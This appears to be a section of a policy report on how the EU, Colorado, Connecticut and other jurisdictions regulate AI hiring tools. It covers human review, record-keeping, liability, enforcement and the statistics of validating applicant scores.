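The EU's AI Act already bans AI that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025 and, under the European Commission's guidelines, covers job applicants. One reason the Act gives for the ban is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. Lisa Feldman Barrett raised the same objection to HireVue's facial analysis.

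The ban would rule out software that estimates from an applicant's face how excited she is about a task. It doesn't cover software that looks for enthusiastic words in a transcript, because text isn't biometric data. Conscientiousness isn't an emotion, so a personality score like the one that rose when reporters added a bookshelf may be high-risk instead of illegal. The vendor would then have to show that the score was accurate, starting in December 2027.

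### Human review

Colorado requires employers to offer rejected applicants a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence without defaulting to the software's output. The recruiters who chose finalists from micro1's summaries without opening the interviews would probably not meet this standard. A reviewer who learned that the even-birthday ranker used birthdays would presumably overrule it, but only applicants who requested a review would benefit.

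The EU will require employers to assign trained people to oversee high-risk tools, and vendors to design the tools so that those people can recognise their own tendency to over-rely on them. European privacy law can also apply to vendors. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a CV ranker. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, lets companies make more fully automated decisions, although people can still contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

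Colorado's October draft tries to settle when software has influenced a decision. It presumes influence if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a ranker and a recruiter each reject 90% of applicants, and the recruiter looks at the scores but ignores them. They would still agree this often by chance:

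$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

So the presumption would apply to 82% of the decisions even though the software had no effect. The employer can rebut it with evidence of independent review. That burden seems fair, since only the employer can know what its recruiters read, but it requires records that many employers don't keep now.

### Records, liability and enforcement

California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years. Colorado will require companies to keep, for three years, enough records to show that they complied with its law, which may include the version of the software they used. Without a record of the version, an applicant who sues two years after a rejection may end up testing a different model from the one that scored her. Neither law requires employers to publish these records.

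Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers accused of discrimination from defending themselves by pointing out that they used an automated tool. They can still present their bias testing, and nothing in the clause appears to stop them from arguing that a requirement is job-related. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state, but Colorado's law has a similar clause, effective in January, that isn't limited to employment.

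Colorado also has courts divide fault between vendor and employer in cases under its discrimination laws. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. Contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party are void, with an exception for vendors whose customers misuse the tool. These rules partly address the objection that vendors shouldn't be liable for how their customers use a score.

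Only each state's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties in Colorado and the notice duties in Connecticut. Colorado's legislature gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. New York City's experience suggests that laws like these won't achieve much if the regulator waits for complaints.

### What the law should measure

Laws based on outcome statistics can in principle let useless tools pass, as critics argue and the even-birthday ranker shows. Raghavan and colleagues found more vendors discussing adverse impact or legal compliance than describing how they had validated their products, which is some evidence that vendors measure what the law covers. Useless scores also occur in commercial products, including the tool that gave an applicant speaking German 6 out of 9 for English.

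This evidence comes from different products. pymetrics passed an audit that didn't examine validity, which doesn't show that its games are useless. Curious Thing gave an absurd score, but nobody published its impact ratios, so we can't tell whether it would pass an audit. The critics have shown that a useless tool could pass, but they haven't shown how many have.

Business groups complain that the cost of overlapping duties outweighs the protection they provide. Their best evidence is that an employer recruiting across the country may need separate notices for New York City, Illinois, Colorado, California and Connecticut, each with its own trigger and contents. Crenshaw also objects to a draft Colorado rule that would make employers identify data sources by name, including those a vendor used, and asks for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. NFIB, a small-business group,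 made similar complaints about the Illinois draft. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked Colorado for stronger rules.

The burden is real, but its size is unknown. Crenshaw criticises Colorado for publishing no quantitative analysis of the rules' costs, and without one it is hard to defend the claim that those costs outweigh the protection the rules provide. Much of the overlap also concerns notices, which a company can largely write once and adapt.

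Proving validity is harder for a small employer. The number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of $r$ at the usual significance level is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

To detect a correlation of 0.24, the figure for HireVue, a study would need about 134 people with both a score and a measure of job performance. To detect a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 780. A company that hires ten payroll clerks a year would take about 13 years to reach 134, and the vendor would have replaced the software long before then.

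A vendor with hundreds of customers could do the study much sooner, so it makes more sense to put this duty on vendors, as the EU does for accuracy. One study could also serve customers in every state, which would avoid some of the duplication that business groups complain about. But vendors would have to report results by type of job, because a pooled correlation could hide jobs where the score predicts nothing, much as pymetrics' pooled impact ratios hid the positions with large racial gaps.
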